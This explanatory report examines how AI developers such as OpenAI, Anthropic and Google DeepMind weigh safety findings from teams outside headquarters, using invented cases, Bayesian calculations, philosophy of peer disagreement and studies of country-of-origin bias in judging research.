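# How AI companies weigh safety findings from teams outside headquarters

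## What counts as discounting a safety finding, and who decides inside an AI company?

Companies that build large AI models test them for harmful behaviour before and after release, and no longer do all of this work in one place. OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety staff in London as well as San Francisco, and companies also use contractors and outside institutes. A few people at one site usually decide whether to release a model. They may work in a different country from the people who find a problem, and may give the finding less weight because it came from far away.

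In an invented case, a company based in San Francisco has a small team in Nairobi. The team asks the company's newest model, in Swahili, how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler, wording the question 200 different ways. Nine answers give a dose high enough to injure the child's liver. The team reports this and asks to delay the launch, which is four days away. Staff in San Francisco run their own medical safety tests, which include Swahili, and find no problems.

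Both results can be correct. San Francisco's Swahili questions may be machine translations that no parent would type. The Nairobi team may have tested an earlier version of the model, or tested it without the filter planned for the public product. Sample size alone could explain the difference. If the true rate of dangerous answers is nine in 200 and headquarters asked only 20 questions, it would see no dangerous answers about 40% of the time. The trouble starts when nobody swaps the two sets of questions, which could probably settle the matter in an afternoon.

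### Findings, judgments and standing

The nine answers, with their transcripts, are a *safety finding*, meaning a reported observation, with its evidence, that a model, product or process may cause harm. The request for a delay is a *safety judgment*, a conclusion, based on findings, about how serious a risk is and what to do about it. A team can be excellent at one and mediocre at the other. For example, the Nairobi testers know how a Swahili-speaking parent would interpret the answers, but they may not know which filters the company plans to ship.

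*Headquarters* means the site or group that makes the final decision on release, which need not be in California. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Cohere of Canada. A *distant team* is any team doing safety work away from headquarters, so for Naver, a safety team in San Francisco would be a distant team. A *partner-country team* is a distant team whose members work for a contractor, joint venture or partner institution in another country.

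Teams outside headquarters vary widely in formal standing. A remote employee in London has the same employer as a colleague in San Francisco, and usually the same access to internal documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risk from its models, commits the company to sharing lightly redacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff and sets no condition about location.

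A subsidiary is a separate legal entity with its own directors, and the law can place duties on it directly. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the company's most capable models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice for such models. Its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". An American entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law. The Irish directors therefore have a legal role that no research team in London has, but the framework does not mention any power for them to stop a release.

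An acquired laboratory may keep its own leadership and review bodies. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with one of its own research groups in 2023. The combined laboratory now approves model releases in its own forum, so by the definition above, headquarters for those releases is inside the laboratory.

Contractors and partner institutions have only the rights their contracts give them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes some of the terms. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models and monitoring systems. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking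 to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. These are good terms for an outsider, and a firm in another country that is paid by the hour to test a model's answers is unlikely to have anything like them.

### Four ways a finding can fail

If the imaginary model ships on schedule and Swahili-speaking parents get the bad doses, a journalist may think San Francisco ignored its Kenyan staff. Perhaps it did, but there are several possible explanations. The Nairobi team may never have sent the finding, because somebody thought it too small to raise four days before a launch or remembered that the last such message was badly received. The team may have sent it, but a regional manager cut it from the weekly summary, or it sat in a queue that nobody on the release side reads. The right person may have read it but taken "Swahili output problems" for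 a complaint about grammar. Or the release staff may have understood the finding and given it too little weight.

*Fair weight* is the influence a finding deserves given its evidence and its source's record of being right, which a company can at least roughly calculate. *Discounting* means giving a finding less than fair weight because of where it comes from. Suppose a team in Nairobi sends transcripts to headquarters in San Francisco, and the launch goes ahead. The test is whether the same transcripts would have delayed the launch if they had come from a team on the next floor with an equal record. If so, headquarters discounted the finding. If the release staff would have launched anyway, the company has a broader problem with safety findings that has little to do with distance. Giving less weight to a team whose last six alarms were false is not discounting, provided somebody counted the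 alarms rather than relying on memory.

An *origin cue* is information about a source's country, institution, office or accent that is not evidence for the finding. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a fact about the source counts as evidence. Testers who grew up speaking Swahili deserve more trust about Swahili, but the fact that they work in a small office the release staff have never visited has no bearing on whether their finding about paracetamol is correct.

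The four are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Hiding the name of the reporting office might help against discounting, but it does nothing for a finding that nobody sent. Telling the four apart requires records, and a company may have only some of the records it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, commits the company to documenting the relevant reports made to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews risk before a launch, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Such records could help an investigator distinguish a misunderstood report from an underweighted one, but they could not reveal a report that stalled in Nairobi before reaching the group.

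One failure can also cause another. A team that sees headquarters dismiss two good findings may reasonably keep the third to itself, and an auditor who looks only at the third will conclude that the team wasn't paying attention.

### Credibility, weight and the right to decide

A source's credibility has two parts, perceived competence and perceived honesty. Someone who doubts the Nairobi team's competence might ask whether it used the right version and knows how to grade a medical answer. Someone who doubts its honesty might ask whether the office wants a larger budget, whether a local regulator is pressuring it, or whether the contractor earns a bonus for each problem found.

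A reviewer may doubt a team's competence and expect its reports to miss real problems and include imaginary ones, or doubt its honesty and expect the reports to lean one way. Sharing the method addresses doubts about competence fairly well. It does much less for doubts about honesty, which call for raw transcripts or for someone else to repeat the test. The direction of the suspected bias also matters. A contractor who fears losing the account has a motive to keep quiet about problems, so a reviewer has less reason to suspect dishonesty when that contractor reports one.

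Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports also separate competence from honesty. For competence, Anthropic asks for significant experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities. It judges honesty by circumstances rather than character, asking for incentives that make candour likely and ruling out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Many contractors would fail this second test, but the criteria were written for outside reviewers and do not settle how anyone should treat a contractor's finding.

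Headquarters can believe everything in a team's report and still overrule the team, because being believed does not give a team a *decision right*, the formal authority to decide rather than just be consulted. Headquarters in San Francisco might accept that the nine answers are dangerous and launch anyway because a filter already catches them, because the product will not be on sale in East Africa until the spring, or because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm. That may be a bad decision, but it is not discounting the finding.

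Anthropic's and OpenAI's published policies allow them to release a model despite identified risks, so a release doesn't imply that either company disbelieved the people who identified those risks. Anthropic commits to explaining in each risk report whether, and if so why, it thinks the benefits of its models justify the identified risks. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, subject to conditions that include a public acknowledgement.

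Companies can also overrule safety teams at headquarters. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, but the company's leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation." A London researcher whose advice fails to stop a launch may be in the same position as a safety adviser who works next door to the chief executive. To show that a company discounted the London advice, one would have to show that it gave that advice less weight than equal advice from nearby.

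### Who makes the release decision

OpenAI's arrangements are the most fully documented of the five large developers considered here, and have been changing. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile test results, plus "any noteworthy observations" that affect how to read them, into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the go or no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk, and the board may reverse that decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The membership rules call for a diversity of perspectives but include no requirement about where members work, so offices outside headquarters have no guaranteed seat.

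Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, from the same month, reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team in July and passed its work to senior staff in existing teams, split by subject. OpenAI disputes that account. The Next Web also noted that OpenAI had not said who decided in early August to slow its next model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, described safety reviews at each stage of a model's life, with determinations that "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and oversight by a board committee. That wording is looser than the 2025 version, under which the group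 reviews every covered deployment.

OpenAI's safety work is spread more widely than its release authority. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company said London researchers would "own key components" of frontier model development, including evaluation and alignment work. "Own" here refers to doing the work, and the statement doesn't transfer any release decisions. OpenAI's job advertisements place *Data Scientist, Safety* in London, along with *Software Engineer, Integrity Foundations*, which belongs to a new team working against misuse of the company's platforms. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a Preparedness post, is in San Francisco. Job advertisements are weak evidence, since they show where a company wants to hire but little about whom it listens to.

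At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the board's members. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

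At Anthropic, internal feedback on a draft risk report goes to the two decision-makers and afterwards to the board and the trust. A London employee's objection therefore reaches them in writing if it is included in the feedback. The policy identifies the decision-makers by role and doesn't specify a city, but Anthropic's head office is in San Francisco.

Anthropic does a good deal of safety work outside the United States. It has advertised for an alignment science team in London, which studies, among other things, how to keep powerful models under control even if they turn out to be untrustworthy. Its *Join our team* page, in a copy from April 2026, lists alignment posts in both London and San Francisco, and a post in San Francisco on the cyber red team, whose staff attack the model to find its weaknesses. A month earlier, *Software Engineer, Safeguards Infrastructure* (2026) offered a London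 job building oversight mechanisms. *EMEA Security Operations Coordinator* also mentions offices in Dublin and Zurich, though an office is not evidence of safety work.

Google DeepMind does not fit the usual picture of an American centre and a foreign outpost, because its staff are divided between London and California. It employs around 2,000 people in the UK, by Tech.eu's count. Google (2026) states that model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases", while launches of applications built on those models go through separate reviews. A council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members complements these forums. Google does not give the Launch Review forum's location in the passage that introduces it, so calling either London or California the distant site would be a guess.

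The laboratory also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates research, projects and collaborations. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council is co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter writer frontierrisk called that section thin and complained that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

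This report has little information about who makes these decisions at Meta and Microsoft. Meta announced a new Advanced AI Scaling Framework and a safety report on its Muse Spark model in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026). Microsoft has a Frontier Governance Framework, one of the twelve policies on METR's list. The existence of a policy doesn't establish who signs off on a release, or from which city, and it would be unwise to assume that either company copies OpenAI or Anthropic.

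The bodies described above handle a narrower set of decisions than it seems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capability, cyberattack capability and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's risk reports deal with catastrophic risks. A wrong dose of paracetamol in Swahili fits none of those categories, so the Nairobi finding would probably never reach those bodies. It would go to whatever process handles ordinary product harm, which the catastrophic-risk frameworks aren't meant to describe. Distant teams may be the most likely to notice this sort of harm, in local languages and habits, but the public record of who decides is weakest for these cases.

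### The evidence on discounting

Company policies show who has formal authority to decide and whom the decision-makers must consult, but they cannot show how seriously anyone took a particular report. Incident reports, court filings, press investigations and former employees' accounts can show that in individual cases. Such cases surface mostly when something has gone wrong or someone has fallen out with the company, so they are a poor guide to how often companies discount safety findings.

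An AI company could measure discounting by origin directly by giving release staff matched findings that differ only in the office named at the top, and comparing the weight they give to each. It could also check its archive to see whether correct findings from abroad took longer to change a decision than correct findings from headquarters. No company or academic group appears to have published either kind of study. The closest measurements come from studies outside the industry, of medical reviewers judging research from different countries, multinational firms dealing with their foreign subsidiaries, and groups picking out their experts. These can show that people discount by origin in settings that resemble an AI company's, but the size of the effect inside OpenAI or Anthropic is unknown.

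## How much weight should headquarters give a distant team's finding?

Judging whether headquarters gave a finding too little weight requires a standard for how much it deserved. Probability theory provides one. To use it, a company has to estimate how common serious flaws are, and how often each team's test catches a flaw or raises a false alarm. Most companies will have only rough estimates, but these are enough to show which assumption a decision depends on most.

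In another invented example, a company has its headquarters in San Francisco and a safety team in Hyderabad. The Hyderabad team reports that the new model will coach a user through a phone scam if the request is in Hindi. Headquarters has run its own fraud tests in Hindi and English and found no problems.

### From the prior to the decision

Suppose one in twenty of the company's earlier models had a serious flaw of this kind at the same stage. Before seeing any test results, release staff should put the probability of a flaw at 5%. The odds are then 1 to 19, or one flawed model for every 19 sound ones. Statisticians call these the *prior odds*.

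The Hyderabad test catches 80% of real flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. An alarm from Hyderabad is therefore eight times as probable if the flaw is real as if it is not, and eight is the alarm's *likelihood ratio*. Headquarters' test catches 70% of real flaws, also with 10% false alarms. It comes back clean for 30% of flawed models and 90% of sound ones, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of one third. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives the *posterior odds*, meaning the odds after seeing the evidence:

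1/19 × 8 × 1/3 = 8/57

Odds of 8 to 57 are a probability of 8 in 65, or about 12%.

Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 2,000 models, 100 have the flaw and 1,900 do not. The Hyderabad test raises an alarm on 80 of the flawed models and 190 of the sound ones. Headquarters' test then passes 24 of those 80 and 171 of those 190. So 24 of the 195 models with the same pair of results as this one are flawed. The alarm is much stronger evidence here than the clean result, so the two don't cancel out.

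Whether a 12% chance of a serious flaw justifies a delay depends on the stakes. A delay causes the same loss whether or not the flaw is real. Shipping causes a large loss only if the model is flawed, so its expected loss is the probability of a flaw multiplied by that large loss. Headquarters should delay when the probability of a serious flaw exceeds the loss from delay divided by the loss from shipping the flaw. If shipping the flaw would cause ten times the loss of a delay, the threshold is 10%, and a 12% chance is enough to justify delaying.

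Now suppose release staff assume, without checking, that the Hyderabad test catches only 60% of flaws and raises false alarms on 30% of sound models. The alarm's likelihood ratio falls from eight to two, and the estimated probability of a flaw is about 3%. The model ships, even though nobody ignored the report or called the team incompetent.

A much smaller change would have been enough to flip the decision. It flips once the alarm's ratio drops below about 6.3, which happens if staff believe the Hyderabad false alarm rate is 13% rather than 10%. Hardly any company has enough records to distinguish those two rates, because three false alarms in 30 sound models is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The prior matters just as much, since a prior of 4% puts the answer exactly on the threshold. The rule also depends on engineers being able to fix the flaw during a delay.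 If they would succeed only 80% of the time, the threshold rises to 12.5% and shipping narrowly becomes the right choice.

In close cases like this one, a mistake also costs little, since shipping at a true probability of 12% costs on average 1.2 times as much as delaying. The discount from eight to two changes the decision only when the loss is between about 8 and 30 times the cost of delay. Below that range the company should ship with or without the discount, and above it the company should delay either way. Near the top of the range, the discount leads the company to ship when shipping costs on average about three and a half times as much as delaying.

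### Tests that could not have found the flaw

Suppose headquarters tested only in English and the flaw appears only in Hindi. The English test would come back clean 90% of the time whether or not the model has the flaw, so its likelihood ratio is one and a clean result shouldn't change anyone's estimate. Based on the Hyderabad alarm alone, the probability of a flaw is about 30%, three times the threshold.

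Staff may not know whether the flaw is confined to Hindi. If they think half of such flaws are confined to one language, the clean English result has a likelihood ratio of two thirds, and the probability that the flaw is real is about 22%. Staff would need data to know how often flaws appear in only one language, but headquarters can check in a few minutes which languages its own test covered.

The 70% catch rate was for a test that could have found the flaw. People can easily misapply it to a test that could not, because the dashboard still shows the same number.

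### Several teams that share their tools

If three headquarters teams test the model and find nothing, the weight of their results depends on how independent the tests were. If each clean result is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of one third, the probability of a flaw falls to about 1.5%, and headquarters has a better argument than the Hyderabad team. But if the three teams used the same prompts and the same grading software, the others will probably miss any flaw that one of them misses. If the overlap is complete, they have run one test three times and the probability is still 12%.

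In most real cases, the teams' errors are partly correlated. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. With three teams and a correlation of 0.5, the three clean results count as 1.5 independent results. That puts the probability of a flaw at roughly 7.5%, which is low enough to ship. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as about 1.15, the probability is a little over 10%, and the company should delay.

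Researchers have measured this effect in AI judges, which safety teams may use to grade thousands of transcripts. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the roughly 1,000 test items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34). The panel still outperformed each individual judge.

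Using different models therefore helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors. None of these studies measured human safety teams, whose errors could be more or less correlated. They do suggest that headquarters should not count three teams as three votes merely because they have different names, or three foreign offices as three votes if all of them ran Hyderabad's prompts.

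### Fair and unfair reasons for a lower weight

A reason to trust a distant team less is fair if it changes one of the numbers in the calculation. Release staff should be able to say which number, and by roughly how much.

Poorer access to the model is a common fair reason to give a distant team's finding less weight. A team that tested last month's version may report a flaw that engineers have since fixed, which raises its false alarm rate for the current version. Headquarters can usually solve this problem by giving the team the current version. Limited access can also make a team miss flaws, which is different from raising false alarms. A team that catches only 40% of flaws but raises false alarms on only 5% of sound models has a likelihood ratio of eight, the same as the Hyderabad team. Its alarms deserve the same weight, though its clean results deserve less.

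A weak record is also a fair reason to give a team's finding less weight. A new team has no record, so staff should be uncertain about its error rates, but they should be equally uncertain about a new team in San Francisco.

Local incentives can make a distant team's alarm weaker or stronger evidence of a flaw. If a contractor earns a bonus per problem and its false alarm rate rises to 30%, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and the probability of a flaw is between 4% and 5%. A contractor afraid of losing the account might catch only 60% of flaws but raise false alarms on only 4% of sound models, so its alarm would have a ratio of 15 and the probability would be about 21%. Incentives can affect headquarters too, since testers who know that the launch date is fixed may look less hard, and their clean result then deserves less weight.

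A team's unfamiliarity with the whole system is harder to account for. The Hyderabad team may not know that the finished product includes a fraud filter. If the filter blocks half the harmful answers, the loss from shipping is halved, the threshold rises to 20%, and the company can reasonably ship at 12%. But the filter doesn't affect whether the model coaches scammers, so it is no reason to distrust the test, and staff who use it to lower both the loss and the team's credibility are counting it twice.

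To check whether they are discounting a finding unfairly, staff can write down the catch rate and false alarm rate they would assign if a San Francisco team with the same record and incentives had run the same prompts on the same version of the model. If they write 80% and 10% for San Francisco but 60% and 30% for Hyderabad, only location can explain the gap. The discount in this case lowers the estimated probability that the finding is correct from 12% to 3%.

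### Disagreement over the same evidence

The two sites could probably resolve much of the conflict by exchanging transcripts. They might still read the same 200 answers and disagree about whether a real scammer would find them useful. Philosophers call it *peer disagreement* when people with the same evidence and equal ability reach different conclusions.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Elga defends the *equal weight view*, on which two equally good judges who disagree should each think the other just as likely to be right. He imagines two such judges who watch the same horse race and name different winners. If each were entitled to be 70% confident in their own verdict, then after many such disagreements each could become almost certain of being the better judge, without ever learning who really won. Elga thinks it is absurd to reach that conclusion from the disagreements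 alone.

A release office's own records can mislead it about a distant team's reliability. If it logs every alarm it overruled from a Hyderabad team as false, then after ten such alarms the team will look unreliable, though the only evidence is the office's own opinion. The office can also miscount alarms it acted on, because a flaw that engineers fix before launch never harms anyone, and a year later it may look as if there was no flaw.

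Elga's rule also covers advisers who are better or worse than oneself. When people disagree, each should ask how likely they would have thought they were to be right before working through the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If a friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day was hot, that counts against the friend. For headquarters, this means estimating the Hyderabad test's accuracy before the results arrive, and revising that estimate only for a reason such as the test having been run on the wrong model version, not because it dislikes the result.

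Elga accepts a loophole: someone who thinks an adviser has been wrong about many closely related questions need not treat that adviser as an equal. His example is two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. If San Francisco and Hyderabad have argued for years about what counts as a harmful answer, San Francisco could use this reasoning to dismiss Hyderabad's next report. Elga's answer is plausible for abortion, where no independent check can settle the disagreement, but a company can often check who was right by looking at what happened to users.

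Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. In general, he thinks a person should judge who made the mistake without relying on the disputed reasoning. If one friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the other could reasonably dismiss the answer, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic and the first friend evidently hadn't done it.

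Headquarters sometimes has a reason to discount a distant team's finding that doesn't depend on its own view of the dispute, for instance if the Hyderabad transcripts turn out to come from another company's model. Its reviewers' judgment that the answers were harmless is not such a reason, because that judgment is what the teams disagree about.

Christensen also discusses two people who poll separate samples of voters and get conflicting results, which is closer to the position of two safety teams before they exchange transcripts. He argues that even a result from a slightly smaller sample should substantially change the other pollster's view. For safety tests, however, averaging the two opinions would be a mistake. If both sites had raised alarms, each would put the probability of a flaw at about 28% on its own evidence, and the average would be the same. Multiplying the likelihood ratios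 gives 75%, because two independent alarms are much stronger evidence than one. Averaging makes more sense once both sites have read everything and differ only in judgment.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) rejects the equal weight view even for peers. Suppose one person is 80% confident of a claim, another is 20% confident, and their shared evidence supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly finds it implausible that someone who read the evidence correctly should have to move as far as someone who misread it. He adds that, under the same view, two people at 70% and 90% would settle on 80% even if their evidence supported only 30%. On his *total evidence view*, the opinions count as evidence alongside the original evidence, and their relative weight varies from case to case.

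But Kelly thinks that even someone who has reasoned correctly should take other people's disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof, which one colleague after another then examines and rejects. She should become less confident, because she cannot be certain that she reasoned correctly. Her proof still counts in her favour, but the opinions of enough independent dissenters would outweigh it.

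Suppose that after reading the same transcripts, the Hyderabad team puts the probability of a serious flaw at 40% and the San Francisco team puts it at 4%. Under equal weight, the company should use 22% and delay. If Kelly is right and the transcripts really support 4%, the right figure is somewhere between 4% and 22%, which could be on either side of the 10% threshold. On either view, the San Francisco team should raise its estimate. Someone has to reread the transcripts to find out what they support. Both teams will believe they read them correctly, and headquarters makes the decision, so in practice it could easily use Kelly's view to justify trusting itself. Equal weight is probably the safer default when there is no time for a third reader, and Kelly's view is a good reason to find one when there is.

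*Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) raises another objection to the equal weight view. Not everyone believes the view, so by its own standard, anyone who does should become less confident in it on learning this. This is awkward for a theory of rational belief but less of a problem for a company, whose staff can follow a procedure without being convinced of the philosophy behind it.

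### When release staff cannot judge the question themselves

Elga deliberately leaves open how to decide whether an adviser is good. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up a version of that question by asking how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Release staff who don't read Hindi are novices about the Hyderabad transcripts, even if they know more than anyone about the model. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, others' assessments of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

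Novices usually can't check an expert's argument directly, but they can see whether one side answers the other's objections. If the San Francisco team calls the Hindi prompts unnatural and the Hyderabad team answers with real messages from scammers, but the San Francisco team never explains why its own prompts were machine translations, that is some evidence for the Hyderabad team's finding. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. This matters when one team is arguing in its second language on a late-night call.

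Agreement needs the same care as the three headquarters teams did. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the number of followers should not impress anyone. He also notes that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. A degree from a university that a San Francisco reviewer knows may show only that the tester was trained to think as people in San Francisco do, which is of little use for finding what they missed.

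Release staff can account for interests and track records by adjusting the catch and false alarm rates. When there is no track record and both sides have something to gain, staff can still, at little cost, pay a Hindi speaker who works for neither office to read the 200 answers.

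## Does the country or institution behind a finding change how it is judged?

Release staff who cannot read Hindi transcripts can still see which office sent them, and this could affect their judgment. Experiments have tested for this kind of effect by giving people the same document under the names of different countries or institutions and comparing their verdicts. Most used abstracts of scientific papers, often in medicine. The effects are usually small and sometimes absent. In the trial best able to detect them, the name had more effect on whether people would pass a finding on than on how they graded its evidence.

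### The same abstract from Germany and Malawi

Harris, Macinko and colleagues (2015), in *Does a research article's country of origin affect perception of its quality*, emailed about 9,400 faculty members at accredited American schools and programmes of public health an invitation to what was presented as a survey on speed reading. The 899 people who finished it each read four abstracts of real studies, all of which had met the quality standards for a Cochrane Review, a type of systematic summary of medical evidence. The researchers had replaced the real universities with others. Half the participants saw the first and fourth abstracts attributed to universities in the UK and Germany, and the second and third to universities in Malawi and Ethiopia. The other half saw the reverse. Participants rated the strength of the evidence from 1 to 10, and then how likely they were to recommend the abstract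 to a colleague.

For three of the four abstracts, the country made no detectable difference to ratings of either strength of evidence or recommendation. The fourth described a randomised drug trial, and participants gave it an average of 6.05 for recommendation when it was labelled as British and 5.68 when it was labelled as Malawian. The British label raised the odds of a higher rating by 28% (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.62), but the true effect could be close to nothing. The abstract's average ratings for strength of evidence were 6.92 with the British label and 6.76 with the Malawian one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

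The one positive result may be due to chance. Eight independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. The chance here is somewhat lower, because people who thought the evidence was strong also tended to recommend the abstract. For the other three abstracts, the average recommendation was slightly higher under the African label. Harris and his colleagues had expected a clear bias but concluded that these academics mostly judged research by its content. However, fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and the trial could easily have missed differences smaller than about a third of a point.

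A trial can detect smaller effects if each person rates the same abstract under both labels, because differences between harsh and generous raters then cancel out. Harris's group published a trial of this kind in 2017. They recruited 551 clinicians in England, again for a supposed speed-reading survey, and 347 of them came back a month later to rate the same abstracts. Between the two rounds, the researchers switched the sources between rich countries (Harvard or Freiburg) and poor ones (Addis Ababa in Ethiopia or Mzuzu in Malawi), and only three people noticed.

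Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, describes two further checks. Some abstracts carried an Oxford label in both rounds, and their ratings did not change, which suggests that people weren't simply marking differently the second time. The researchers also varied the journal between the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the obscure *Journal of Community Medicine and Health Education*. This had no effect on ratings, which surprised and pleased Smith, a former editor of *The BMJ*.

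*The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial's results on a scale from 0 to 100. A rich-country label raised ratings of an abstract's relevance by 4.50 points (95% confidence interval 3.16 to 5.83) and the likelihood of recommending it by 3.05 points (1.77 to 4.33). The label also raised ratings of the strength of the evidence by 1.35 points, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (−0.06 to 2.76). The trial therefore doesn't settle whether origin changes how strong people think evidence is. The data are consistent with anything from no effect to one nearly as large as the average effect on recommendations.

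Press accounts made the effects sound larger. Smith wrote that clinicians scored the poor-country abstracts "around 25%" lower on relevance and recommendation, but Reuters Health's *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations* gives 25% as the largest single gap, for the relevance of a cholesterol drug trial. The article also says clinicians tended to rate evidence from poor countries as weaker, a stronger claim than the overall result supports. The blog Healthcare Economist more carefully notes that the difference in perceived strength was not significant for three of the four abstracts.

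Harris's group thinks ratings of strength did not drop because doctors have well-known criteria for judging evidence, which leave less room for bias, but there is no such checklist for relevance. Doctors may also have been partly justified in considering the country when they rated relevance. A doctor in Leeds might reasonably wonder whether a cholesterol drug would work the same way in her patients as in Ethiopian patients, who may eat differently and have other illnesses. We cannot tell from the trial how much of the difference in relevance ratings came from such concerns and how much from prejudice.

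### Associations between wealth and good research

The group also tried to measure attitudes that people might not admit to or be aware of. In *Measuring the bias against low-income country research*, Harris, Macinko and colleagues (2017) used the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. In one round, participants press one key for rich countries and words describing good research, such as "precise" and "credible", and another key for poor countries and words such as "vague" and "dishonest". Another round swaps the pairings. Someone who sorts faster when rich countries share a key with good research is said to associate the two.

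The researchers collected 321 tests, mainly through American health research networks. The average score was 0.57, which they class as a moderately strong association between rich countries and good research. More than 80% of participants showed at least a slight association in that direction. For comparison, similar tests of the association between men and science give about 0.72. Peer reviewers scored lower than other people (0.53 against 0.61), but still clearly associated rich countries with good research.

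The survey also asked participants directly whether poor countries are as likely as rich ones to produce good research, and 42% agreed. Smith reports that the other 58% disagreed, but that group includes everyone who gave a neutral answer. The people who agreed had about the same implicit scores as those who didn't.

The test has serious limits, many of which Harris and his colleagues acknowledge. Its purpose is obvious to the people taking it. The participants selected themselves and could take the test more than once. Responses to words like "dishonest" may reflect a general attitude to a country instead of an opinion about its research. Psychologists have also argued for years about what the scores mean, including whether a score of zero indicates no bias.

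The test's biggest limitation for a company worried about discounting is that nobody taking it judged a finding. The abstract trials are better evidence of how people judge findings. They suggest that a fairly strong association can exist alongside quite small effects on judgment, though the two kinds of study used different people.

### Larger and stricter tests

Skopec and colleagues searched for every randomised, controlled study of geographic bias in the assessment of research, and found three among 3,501 titles. One was the English crossover trial, and another was a computer science conference experiment described below. In the third, published in 2000, 264 American physicians rated papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Southern Medical Journal*, or no journal. The more famous journal's name raised ratings by half to three quarters of a point on a scale from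 5 to 25, which was not statistically significant.

Skopec and colleagues conclude that the three trials, despite their flaws, support the view that people favour research from rich countries. That conclusion rests almost entirely on the crossover trial, the only one they consider to be at low risk of bias. Matthew Harris, a co-author of the review, led that trial. The three do not include the 2015 trial, whose results were mostly null.

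Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, ran a much larger experiment and found almost no bias by country or institution. They asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to public health, to rate one abstract each. They published their analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards. Each abstract came from a famous American university such as Harvard or Stanford, a less prestigious American university, or a comparably less prestigious university in southern or eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia, Africa or the Middle East.

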